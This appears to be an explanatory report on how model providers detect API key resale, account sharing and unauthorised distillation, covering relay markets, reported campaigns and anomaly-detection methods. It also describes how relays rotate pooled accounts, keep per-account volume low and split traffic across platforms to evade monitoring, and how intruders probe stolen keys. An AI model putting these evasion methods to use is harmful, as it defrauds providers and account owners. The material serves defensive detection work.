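# Detecting credential resale, account sharing and distillation from API usage without labelled examples

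## What are credential resale, account sharing and distillation, and what can a provider see of them?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Customers either pay a monthly subscription for an app or pay by volume through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. API customers receive one or more API keys, which are secret strings that their software sends with every request. The provider uses the key to decide which account to charge, so anyone who has the key can run up charges on that account.

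API providers' contracts generally restrict credential resale, account sharing and distillation. Providers look for all three in their own traffic records, usually with very few confirmed cases to learn from.

### Telling the three apart

In account sharing, an account's rightful owner lets other people use its credential (a key or a login) for their own everyday purposes. For example, five developers might share one premium subscription.

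In credential resale, somebody sells the use of a credential to others. The seller can hand over the key itself or run a relay, a service that forwards its customers' requests to a provider through accounts the relay controls. The customers use the answers for their own purposes. Some services that forward requests are legitimate. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from "shadow APIs" by whose credential carries the request and whether the route is public. A platform such as OpenRouter discloses where it sends requests, and a self-hosted gateway forwards the user's own key. A shadow API sells access on its own credentials and does not document where the requests go.

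Thieves can resell stolen credentials or use them themselves. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys from a company they had broken into and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The criminals sent the requests themselves through the victim's account, and no sale was involved.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the concern here is distillation without the provider's permission. A laboratory can collect the answers through its own accounts, through a relay, or by buying records of other people's conversations. The provider sees the credential and the request, but it can't see whether the answers are later used for training, because that happens on computers it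 has no access to.

One relay can combine these activities. Suppose a student in Shanghai pays a relay a few yuan and points a coding tool at the relay's address. The relay picks one of its accounts, perhaps one opened with a stolen card, forwards the student's question under that account's key and passes back the answer. The next request under the same key may come from a start-up, and the one after it from a laboratory sending thousands of near-identical prompts to build a training set. All three appear in the provider's log as one customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports a relay that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

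The relay can also keep a copy of the student's conversation and sell it. According to Anthropic's September report, the Chinese company SenseTime trained on exchanges it had bought from data vendors. The report also says that MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, used a shell company to run a relay that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not its own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the relay to harvest the conversations. Because real people wrote these prompts for their own purposes, the text contains no trace of the distillation.

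### The relay market

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) divides the trade into four layers. Card and account merchants supply virtual payment cards and accounts registered in bulk. Pool operators gather dozens or hundreds of accounts behind a single address and switch to another account when a provider flags one. Relays add a billing page and customer support and compete on price. The buyers are mostly individual developers and small companies, with some larger customers who want distillation data. The layers overlap because many operators run both a pool and a relay.

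The prices are hard to explain by honest wholesale buying. At the cheapest relay Lenhard tracks, the median discount from the official price is 97.8%, and one package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. A seller can stay in business at these prices only if its accounts cost almost nothing, because they run on free trials, stolen cards or payments it later reverses, or if it delivers something cheaper than it advertises. Lenhard writes on the blog of Vectoral, a vendor, and quotes anonymous forum users, so his account is better evidence of how the market works than of how large it is.

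The Hacker News reported that Okta, an identity-security company, found more than half a dozen sellers advertising on criminal forums and messaging platforms. One of them, Poison Claude, charges 5 to 15% of the official price and says it pools accounts holding promotional credit, such as the $100 bonus for accounts on Bedrock, the Amazon cloud service that hosts models from several developers. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. A similar service was also small, with nearly 970 users.

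Relays also have respectable customers. Zhang and colleagues traced 17 shadow APIs through code published with academic papers and found them in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed venues. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Lawfare lists professors, students, tech workers, small resellers and hobbyists among the people who finance the trade. Some uses are more troubling. Anthropic's September report describes a network of fake dating apps that reached Claude through resellers and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. It also describes a single account that turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox.

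Much of the market runs on the same software. Eleven of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified use open-source systems, chiefly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI, and Lenhard found one of those two behind almost every relay he examined. The program acts as a dispatcher, the client software that chooses a key for each request from a list it holds. It also retries failed requests and deducts the cost from the customer's balance. Ordinary companies install the same program to share their own accounts among staff, so a provider that recognised it in its traffic would know it had found a gateway, but not whether the gateway was a relay.

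A second source of supply is the free access that providers offer through their websites and apps. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to 64 services as an independent API. Developers created 93% of these projects in 2026. Of the 1,588 separate routes to a model in the projects, 304 choose or rotate among several accounts, which lets an operator combine many free allowances. The most common sources included the chat sites of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, ChatGPT and Gemini, so Chinese laboratories accused of distillation are also losing free capacity to resellers.

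A provider cannot assume that a relay forwards everything its customers send, or that the prompt it receives is the one a customer typed. Of the 24 shadow endpoints that Zhang and colleagues checked, 11 failed tests that try to recognise a model from its answers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With samples that small, the difference between the price groups is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07), and when the team retested 35 combinations of relay and model, the result changed for seven. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text)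 than the official API counted for the same request. These relays may have added text of their own or merely inflated the bill.

### The reported campaigns

Public accusations of distillation go back to early 2025. OpenAI said then that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Google later reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

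Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its February post attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The September report covers seven laboratories and gives counts for five.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Accounts mentioned in September |
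|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | none given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |
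| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – | none given |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. This doesn't establish that distillation grew twelvefold, because the periods differ, Anthropic may have become better at finding the traffic, and an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek were silently passing some of their own customers' questions to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own, while saving at least some of the exchanges for training.

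The number of exchanges per account is more useful for detecting such campaigns. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day was about 850 per account. Zhipu sent about 770,000 exchanges through its cleaning system in ten days, or roughly 280 per account per day if its 273 accounts carried them all. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, which is fewer than six per account per day if spread evenly over its 5,380 accounts. These averages don't show how uneven the load was, but a developer with an automated coding assistant can easily send several hundred requests a day. A simple limit on volume per account would miss Moonshot's relayed traffic.

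The US government also made accusations in 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April warning from the White House, in which the official Michael Kratsios said that the campaigns let foreign actors release seemingly comparable models at a fraction of the cost. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. It also says that companies combine account sharing with distillation, buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers to cut the cost of a campaign. Its list overlaps with Anthropic's but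 adds StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

All these attributions come from the providers or the US government, and both have a stake in the matter. Anthropic's February post presents its findings as an argument for US controls on chip exports. The Chinese embassy called the White House claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Anthropic says it based its February attributions on matching network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's public product plans. Such evidence about identity is much stronger than an odd pattern of use, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because they don't have Anthropic's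 logs.

Unauthorised use that involves stolen cards or keys is a matter for criminal law, but most other unauthorised use is a breach of contract. Hou and colleagues read the terms of 62 services that offer free access and found that 50 restrict redistribution and 48 restrict account sharing. Not everyone accepts that the terms settle what is proper. Zhang and colleagues do not treat a researcher's use of a relay as misconduct in itself, given the prices and regional bans that researchers face. Training on a competitor's answers is not limited to Chinese companies. Engadget reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train models.

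### What a provider records

When a request arrives, the provider's system checks the credential, finds the account behind it, compares the account's usage with its limits, runs the model, and records the new usage against that account, as Hou and colleagues describe. A provider can therefore keep a record of every request and link it to what it knows about the customer, though each part of that record has its own weakness.

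| What the provider can log | What can hide or distort it |
|---|---|
| API key or login, and the account behind it | A relay substitutes its own key for its customers' identities |
| Time of each request | Requests from many people merge into one stream |
| Model requested | The relay, rather than the customer, may have chosen it |
| Token counts for prompt and answer | A relay may add or remove text |
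| The prompt and the answer themselves | Privacy terms may forbid the provider to store or read them |
| Network address | The address may belong to a proxy or a cloud server |
| Device and client software | An intermediary may strip or rewrite the identifying fields |
| Payment method, email address, proof of identity | Virtual cards and false documents; a cloud platform may hold the billing record |

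Two of these gaps exist for legitimate reasons. The first is zero data retention, which some business customers negotiate so that the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. Those customers include hospitals and law firms with good reasons to ask, but Anthropic's September report lists abuse of these arrangements as one way institutions of concern avoid its controls. The second is cloud resale. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud has an account with Amazon, so the model's developer may know much less about who is paying. Anthropic found relays that spread their traffic over its own API and third-party cloud platforms, and the joint advisory says that some aggregators automatically obscure user metadata. In both situations, a campaign can be split so that no single company sees all of it.

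The same advisory lists warning signs to look for in the log, which Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises. They include use around the clock with no idle periods, odd ratios between subscription and API use, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, coordinated behaviour across a pool (a set of accounts that one operator may run), and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Anthropic combines signals of this kind with trained classifiers and can require proof of identity from accounts it suspects. Each sign can also have an innocent cause. For example, a company's overnight batch jobs can keep its account active around the clock, and an employee's metadata changes when they switch laptops.

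### The terms for judging a detector

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Analysts usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. Two prompts that ask for the same kind of answer in different words should score high, so a provider can search for groups of related prompts even when they share no exact phrase.

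Most detectors give each account, group of accounts or stretch of time a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of real abuse that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real abuse, and it depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the abuse is among everything examined. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

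precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 resell access, and a detector catches 90% of the resellers while flagging 1% of honest customers. It flags 900 resellers and 9,990 honest customers, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are resellers, is about 8%. To reach a precision of 90% with the same detection rate, the provider must lower the false-alarm rate to about one honest account in 10,000.

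Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen abusive case higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but it does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with an AUC of 0.99 can still have the 8% precision of the example above. The detection rate at a stated, very low false-alarm rate is closer to what a provider needs to know.

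A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per day or over a longer period. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts each day, and its errors on different days are independent, it flags about 26% of them at least once in a 30-day month.

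## How can unusual use be found without labelled examples?

A provider with thousands of confirmed resellers and distillers on file could train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which combinations of features separate abuse from honest use. Labels help a great deal. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) reports that four unsupervised methods averaged an AUC of 0.62 on logs from the token service of a larger software system, which is only a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A decision tree trained with labels had earlier reached an F1 score of 0.98 on the same service. F1 combines precision with the share of faults found, and 1 is perfect, so it is not interchangeable with AUC.

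### Why labels are scarce and go stale

Abuse is rare, and investigators confirm cases slowly. In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026) at CrowdStrike needed four sources to label abuse of the company's security platform: alerts raised by existing rules and confirmed by investigators, threat-hunting tickets, manual investigations, and mock attacks by the company's own staff. Together, these sources yielded 28 cases over three months.

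Anthropic attributed the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts it reported in February to three laboratories. Accounts under one operator tend to share software, prompts and payment methods, so for training purposes the 24,000 accounts are closer to three examples.

Confirmed cases are also a biased sample, because they include only the abuse somebody caught. If a provider's rules look for stolen cards, most of its confirmed cases will be accounts with stolen cards, and a classifier trained on them will learn to find more of the same. Nobody has checked most of the accounts labelled honest, so the classifier also learns to pass whatever abuse the provider has missed.

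Labels also become less useful over time. An operator who loses many accounts at once has good reason to change the behaviour that exposed them, and legitimate traffic changes with each new model, coding tool and price. A classifier trained in spring may be fitted to a kind of reselling that has disappeared by autumn.

In unsupervised detection, the provider measures how far each account, group or period departs from the rest of the traffic and sends the most unusual ones to a person. This needs no examples of abuse, so it can catch a scheme that nobody has seen before. But it finds rare behaviour, much of which is innocent, and it can miss abuse that is common. The log of a supercomputer named Spirit, one of the log collections that Nyyssölä and colleagues tested, is an extreme case. Two-thirds of its lines are labelled as faults, so faults are the norm, and methods trained on the unfiltered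 log generally did worse than chance at ranking them as unusual. A provider could have the same problem on a free tier where relays open most of the new accounts.

### From the log to the review queue

The analyst first chooses the unit to score. A single request is usually too small. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an attacker who copies three files from a cloud account, leaving a series of listing, version and download calls that each look like a routine read. Similarly, a request to solve a maths problem step by step could come from a student or from someone distilling the model.

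| Unit | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A prompt that copies a known template | Nearly everything else |
| One account over a day | High volume, round-the-clock use | A campaign that keeps each account at ordinary volume |
| A group of accounts | Shared timing, prompts or payment details | Operators whose accounts the analyst put in different groups |
| All traffic over a week | A shift in what customers ask for | Which accounts caused the shift |

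Testing groups of accounts can reveal campaigns that tests of single accounts miss. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, mixed simulated extraction campaigns into a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. Each campaign used 50 accounts, and each account sent about as many prompts as a typical honest user. Tests of single accounts caught these campaigns in at most 1% of weeks, while a test of groups caught one type of campaign in 93% of weeks.

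A time window also has to be long enough to contain a pattern and short enough to allow a timely response. Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, analysed 60 days of API calls to Amazon's cloud from five organisations. They merged calls within 30 minutes that shared the same account, action, resource, client software and error result. This cut one organisation's events from 20.7 million to 522,000. They also had to trace each call to its original account, because users of Amazon's cloud often act through temporary roles. A model provider has a similar problem when one customer holds several keys.

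Next come the features, the numbers that describe each unit. For an API account these might include requests per day, the number of active hours, the ratio of prompt tokens to answer tokens, and the number of countries its addresses come from. Some of the most useful features compare an account with its own past. Drew and colleagues estimate how typical a device attribute x is for a user u as

P(x given u) = (N(x, u) + α) / (N(u) + 1),

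where N(x, u) counts the user's past events with that attribute, N(u) counts all the user's events, and α is a small number that keeps the estimate above zero. A user with 200 events, all in Chrome, scores about 0.995 for Chrome and almost 0 the first time they open Firefox.

The analyst then scales the features. Daily token counts run into the millions and country counts to one or two, so without scaling, any distance measure would depend almost entirely on token counts.

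The scaled features must be compared with a baseline of benign usage, and a clean baseline helps. Across seven log collections, Nyyssölä and colleagues found that removing the faults from the training data raised the average AUC from 0.54 to 0.70. Their labels mark system faults, not abuse, and the gain varied a great deal between collections. A model provider can't remove abuse that it hasn't found. It could build the baseline from customers with verified identities and long payment histories, but those are mostly established companies, so a legitimate hobbyist in Lagos would look unusual by comparison.

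The last technical step is setting the threshold, where methods meant to work without labels tend to use them after all. *Evaluating Temporal and Structural Anomaly Detection Paradigms for DDoS Traffic* (2026), a benchmark on flood attacks, set the share of traffic to flag from the true share of attacks in the data, and acknowledges that a deployed detector would not have this number. Nandan and colleagues adjusted their thresholds after a security expert rated the severity of flagged events. Without labels, a provider can set the threshold by how many cases its investigators can handle in a week, or by how often the detector flags past traffic.

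A person reviews anything that crosses the threshold and can look at payment records, identity documents and, where the terms allow it, the prompts. The reviewers' verdicts become new labels, which are biased towards what the detector already finds.

### Distance from normal

The oldest family of methods scores a unit by how far it lies from the middle of the data. For one feature, the simplest robust version is

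score = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD.

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the accounts' distances from the overall median. The constant 0.6745 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve.

The median and the MAD are useful because the outliers an analyst is looking for barely change them, whereas they distort the mean and the standard deviation. Among ten accounts, for example, none can lie more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is, because its own value inflates the standard deviation.

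If the median account sends 200 requests a day and the MAD is 50, an account that sends 1,200 scores 0.6745 × 1,000 / 50 = 13.5. The usual cut-off is 3.5, which Boris Iglewicz and David Hoaglin recommended in 1993. In this example, every account that sends more than about 460 requests a day would exceed it.

Now suppose the account with 1,200 requests belongs to an insurer that summarises the day's claims every night. It still scores 13.5, because the formula uses only the request count and gives the insurer the same score as a reseller with that count. Raising the threshold enough to stop flagging the insurer would also stop flagging the reseller. More features, such as the number of countries the requests come from, may separate them, but a distiller who works through a single server can resemble the insurer on those as well.

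On the same baseline, the average daily volumes per account in Anthropic's September report would give scores of 8.8 for Alibaba, 1.1 for Zhipu and about −2.6 for Moonshot's relayed traffic.

Request counts are heavily skewed, with a few customers sending thousands of times more than the typical one, so honest heavy users get very high scores. Taking logarithms first lowers these scores. If the MAD of the logarithms is 0.25, the account with 1,200 requests scores about 4.8 instead of 13.5. The score also can't be calculated when more than half of the accounts have the same value, because the MAD is then zero. This can happen on a free tier where most people send nothing on a given day.

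For several features at once, analysts use a distance that P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the account's list of features, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features move together. If requests and tokens have a correlation of 0.9, an account two standard deviations above average on both has a D of about 2, since busy accounts normally use many tokens. One that is two standard deviations above average on requests and two below on tokens has a D of about 8.9, although neither feature's value is remarkable alone.

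Khilar applies the same scaling to what accounts ask about. He turns each account's prompts into a list of numbers describing their topics, then subtracts the average and divides out the covariance of the four preceding weeks. This keeps an account from standing out merely because its interests are popular.

Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal traffic forms a single cluster. API traffic forms several, from uses such as chat apps, coding agents and nightly batch jobs. The overall average can fall in the empty space between these clusters, where an unusual account would score as normal. Abusive accounts in the baseline also stretch the covariance Σ in their own direction, which lowers their distance scores.

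### Isolation forests

Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It skips the description of normal traffic and asks how easily random cuts can separate a point from the others. The algorithm builds many trees. For each one it

1. draws a small random sample of accounts, typically 256;
2. picks a feature at random, and a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum in the sample;
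3. splits the sample at that value, and repeats on each half until every account stands alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

An account with 50 times the usual traffic tends to end up alone after a few cuts, while one in the crowd needs many. If h is an account's average number of cuts across all the trees, its score is

s = 2^(−h / c(n)),

where c(n) is the average number of cuts one would expect in a sample of n, about 10.2 for 256. An account that takes 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5. One that takes four scores 0.76.

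The isolation forest needs no assumption about the shape of normal traffic and can handle normal traffic that forms several clusters. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (2026) uses it to find network attacks and recommends it as lightweight, which is true compared with neural networks. But it was the slowest of the four simple methods that Nyyssölä and colleagues compared, taking about three and a half minutes on a job that k-means finished in ten seconds. It also had the lowest average AUC, 0.57, against 0.65 for k-means, which sorts the data into a fixed number of clusters and scores each point by its distance from the nearest centre. Rankings varied between log collections, so the isolation forest would not necessarily come last on API accounts.

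An isolation forest typically fails when the unusual accounts behave alike, as accounts in a pool can, because separating any one of them from the rest takes many cuts. Building each tree from a small sample reduces this problem. If a campaign holds 5,000 accounts out of a million, a sample of 256 contains one or two of them on average, and each looks isolated. If the campaign's accounts make up 10% of a free tier, the sample contains about 26, and they start to look like a normal group of customers.

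The analyst must also set the share of cases to flag, called the contamination rate. The true share is unknown without labels, so the flood-attack benchmark used its labels to set the rate.

### Density clustering

Clustering groups similar accounts, and a density method does so without being told how many groups to expect. DBSCAN, which Martin Ester, Hans-Peter Kriegel, Jörg Sander and Xiaowei Xu published in 1996, has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least the minimum number of points lie within the radius around it. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, and any other point within the radius of a core point joins as a border point. DBSCAN labels the remaining points noise.

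Noise means only that a point belongs to no dense group. Relays and distillers often appear as clusters, whereas in many security applications analysts treat noise as suspicious because attacks are rare and odd. If one dispatcher feeds three hundred accounts, they may have nearly the same hours, client software and model choices, and so form a tight cluster. A university laboratory with unusual hours and a home-made client ends up as noise, and so does an operator with eight accounts if the minimum cluster size is ten.

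Clusters of honest users are also common. Thousands of developers who use the same coding assistant with its default settings will sit close together. A cluster is therefore a reason to check what its members have in common, which may be a popular product.

DBSCAN's single radius is its main weakness. A radius small enough to separate a pool from its neighbours in a crowded region will turn a sparser region entirely into noise. HDBSCAN, which Ricardo Campello, Davoud Moulavi and Jörg Sander introduced in 2013, removes the need to choose one. It gives each point a core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and then defines the distance between two points a and b as

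max(core distance of a, core distance of b, ordinary distance between a and b).

HDBSCAN first pushes isolated points further from everything else, then builds clusters for every possible radius and keeps the ones that persist over the widest range. The analyst still has to choose a minimum cluster size, which sets the smallest pool of accounts the method can find. Like DBSCAN, it works less well when accounts have hundreds of features, because the distances between points become nearly equal. Analysts usually compress the features first, but this can remove the one detail that linked the accounts in a pool.

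### Change over time

An account that turns into a relay may show a modest but lasting change. E. S. Page devised a test for this in 1954, for factory quality control. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over the baseline day by day:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

Here z(t) is the day's value in standard deviations from the account's baseline, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and S starts at zero. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

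Suppose an account normally sends 200 requests a day with a standard deviation of 74, and its owner starts sharing the key, so traffic settles at about 274. Each day is then one standard deviation above normal, which no sensible daily threshold would flag. A cumulative sum of each day's excess over half a standard deviation grows by about 0.5 a day and crosses an alarm level of 5 after about eleven days.

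With those settings, if days are independent and follow a bell curve, an honest account triggers a false alarm about once every 930 days. For a provider with a million accounts, that is roughly a thousand false alarms a day. Real traffic violates both assumptions, because weekends, exam seasons and product launches produce runs of high days. A start-up whose app has just become popular produces the same usage curve as a key that someone has begun to resell.

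CUSUM also needs earlier behaviour to compare against, and a new account that a relay fills on the day it opens has none. If the baseline keeps updating, abuse can become part of it. The neural network that Nandan and colleagues trained learns which accounts usually act on which resources, and it updates its record with every event. It missed a manual deletion of a storage bucket because the same account had acted on that bucket several times just before, so the model scored the deletion as a repeat.

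Khilar measured how fast false alarms build up when a test runs every week. In about a quarter of runs, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% raised at least one false alarm within 16 abuse-free weeks. He also used a sequential test that accumulates evidence across weeks and holds the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. It took three weeks to flag obvious campaigns that the weekly test flagged in one.

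### Setting thresholds from past periods

Textbook thresholds assume tidy data, so a provider does better to run the detector on its own past traffic and see how ordinary periods score. To target a false-alarm rate of 1% per week, it would set the threshold at the score that only 1% of past weeks exceed. The threshold depends heavily on which past weeks it uses.

Khilar set the threshold once, using the early part of his log, and left it unchanged. The detector then fired on 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign, against a target of 1%. Later weeks had more extreme individual users than any week in the calibration period, and the mix of topics had drifted.

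Another shortcut is to build artificial weeks by drawing accounts at random from the whole history. This gives any number of weeks, but it separates accounts that acted alike in the same week, which is the behaviour that causes false alarms in a test of groups. Suppose 40 students in one class send the same homework problems in the same week. An artificial week drawn from a year of traffic will contain fewer than one of those students on average. Because the artificial weeks contain no homework rush, the threshold comes out too low, and the next real rush sets off the alarm.

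Khilar measured how much honest coordination is lost when prompts are shuffled between accounts, by comparing the strongest pattern that accounts shared in a week with and without shuffling. The pattern in the real log was 1.14 times as strong as in the shuffled log in one period, and 2.22 times as strong in a later one. A provider that set its threshold from shuffled data would have set it slightly too low in the first period and much too low in the second.

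Khilar's remedy is to keep past weeks intact and compare each with the weeks just before it, as the live system would. This works better, though not for every detector. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, one test fired on 0.7% of campaign-free weeks and the others on 2.9% to 14.2%. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two collections of embeddings, fired on 11.6%. On 17 later weeks that he had kept out of the design, his three main detectors fired at 1.8 to 1.9%, and he advises providers to plan for twice the target rate. His data are consumer chats, with scrambled network addresses in place of accounts and at most a few hundred accounts per window, so a large API provider could see different figures.

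Whole weeks are also scarce. When no false alarm occurs in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Khilar's best detector raised no false alarm in 960 test windows, which would put the rate below 0.3%, but the windows came from only 24 weeks. Windows from the same week share the same holidays and news, so he counts weeks instead, which raises the bound to about 12%. On that basis, a provider would need some 300 weeks without a false alarm, nearly six years, to show that its rate is below 1%, and traffic from six years ago would be of little use for judging today's customers. If an operator grows slowly, its traffic can also become part of the calibration weeks and raise the threshold.

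### A test on a security platform

Drew and colleagues built a system of this kind and ran it on live traffic from CrowdStrike's platform, which protects companies' computers. An intruder who takes over a customer's login can use the platform to switch off alarms or test which attacks go unnoticed. The team kept only the actions that could serve these purposes and combined them with the user's device history, network address, company details and any open security tickets.

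An isolation forest scores how unusual each event is, so that the most ordinary ones can be discarded. In the historical data, the most unusual 20% of events included all the known abuse. The most unusual 2.5% included about 40% of it, 16 times what a random 2.5% would contain. Investigators would still be left with mostly harmless events, such as those from a rare but legitimate company VPN.

The team therefore added expert judgement. Investigators ranked risk factors on a scale from "extremely bad" to "somewhat good". For each data source the system computes

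risk = b + D + L − G, limited to between 0 and 1.

Here b is a starting value, D comes from the worst category of factor present, L adds smaller amounts for milder bad factors, and G subtracts for good ones. Each contribution grows as 1 − e^(−αt), where t is the number of factors in the category, so the first counts most and later ones add less and less. A weighted sum combines the source scores with the anomaly score. The system rescales that sum to N, between 0 and 1, and then divides:

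final score = N / (1 + W × (1 − anomaly score)).

An event with bad risk factors but ordinary behaviour therefore drops down the list.

The team compared the system with the company's existing rules by replaying the three months that contained the 28 known cases and by running both side by side on new traffic for five months.

| | New system | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 28 known cases found | 39% | 4% |
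| Alerts that investigators reviewed in the live trial | 173 | 1,925 |
| Real abuse among those alerts | 23 | 71 |
| Precision in the live trial | 13.3% | 3.7% |

The claim that the system is about ten times more effective comes from the replay, in which it caught 11 of 28 cases (39%) and the rules caught 1 (4%). If the rules had caught one more, the ratio would have roughly halved. The confidence intervals are wide, at 24 to 58% for the new system and 1 to 18% for the rules. The team also tuned the weights on the same data used for the comparison, which favours the new system. They say they had too few labels to do otherwise.

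The live trial is better evidence, and the new system's advantage in it is smaller. Its precision was 3.6 times that of the rules, so investigators read seven or eight alerts per real case instead of 27. It also raised 58% fewer alerts, and 19 of the 23 real cases it found had not reached the rules' high-priority queue. But the rules found 71 real cases in total, because investigators reviewed eleven times as many of their alerts. The trial doesn't establish which system misses fewer cases, and the team adjusted features and risk factors during it as false alarms came in.

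It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a model provider. Some of the system's strongest evidence came from people who already suspected a problem, since a link between a user's open ticket and a known attacker counts as "extremely bad". A provider facing a new pool of accounts has no such ticket. CrowdStrike also withholds many of the features to keep attackers from avoiding them, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

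The other CrowdStrike study, on Amazon's cloud logs, had similar results. Over roughly the last three days of each organisation's log, Nandan and colleagues' neural network produced 1,066 alerts, and a security expert judged 942 of them (88%) harmless. A rule-based baseline produced 3,358 alerts, 98% of them harmless. The network found ten events of medium severity or worse, while the rules found one. The expert looked only at flagged events, so the number of real attacks that both methods missed is unknown. The team recommends reviewing a random sample of unflagged events to estimate it, but this takes a lot of work when abuse is rare. If one account in a thousand resells access, an investigator who checks a thousand random accounts will find one reseller on average.

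## Can one account's behaviour show that its key is shared, stolen or resold?

Theft, sharing and resale leave different traces in an account's record. A thief takes over an account that already has a history, so theft is likely to show as a sudden change in behaviour. A shared account mixes several people's habits, perhaps from the day it opened, so there may be no change to find. A resold key shows the habits of many unrelated people, and their requests usually pass through gateway software that leaves its own traces.

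### Stolen keys

The security industry calls running AI models on stolen credentials "LLMjacking". *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes a case observed by the security company Sysdig. Intruders broke into a server through an unpatched web framework, copied the cloud credentials they found and tried to reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services. It sent a deliberately invalid request rather than a real prompt, because the type of error showed whether the credential could use the model. The intruders also checked whether the account kept copies of its prompts and answers. The client identifier on their requests matched OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that lets many people use a set of keys without seeing them. This suggested that the intruders meant to sell access.

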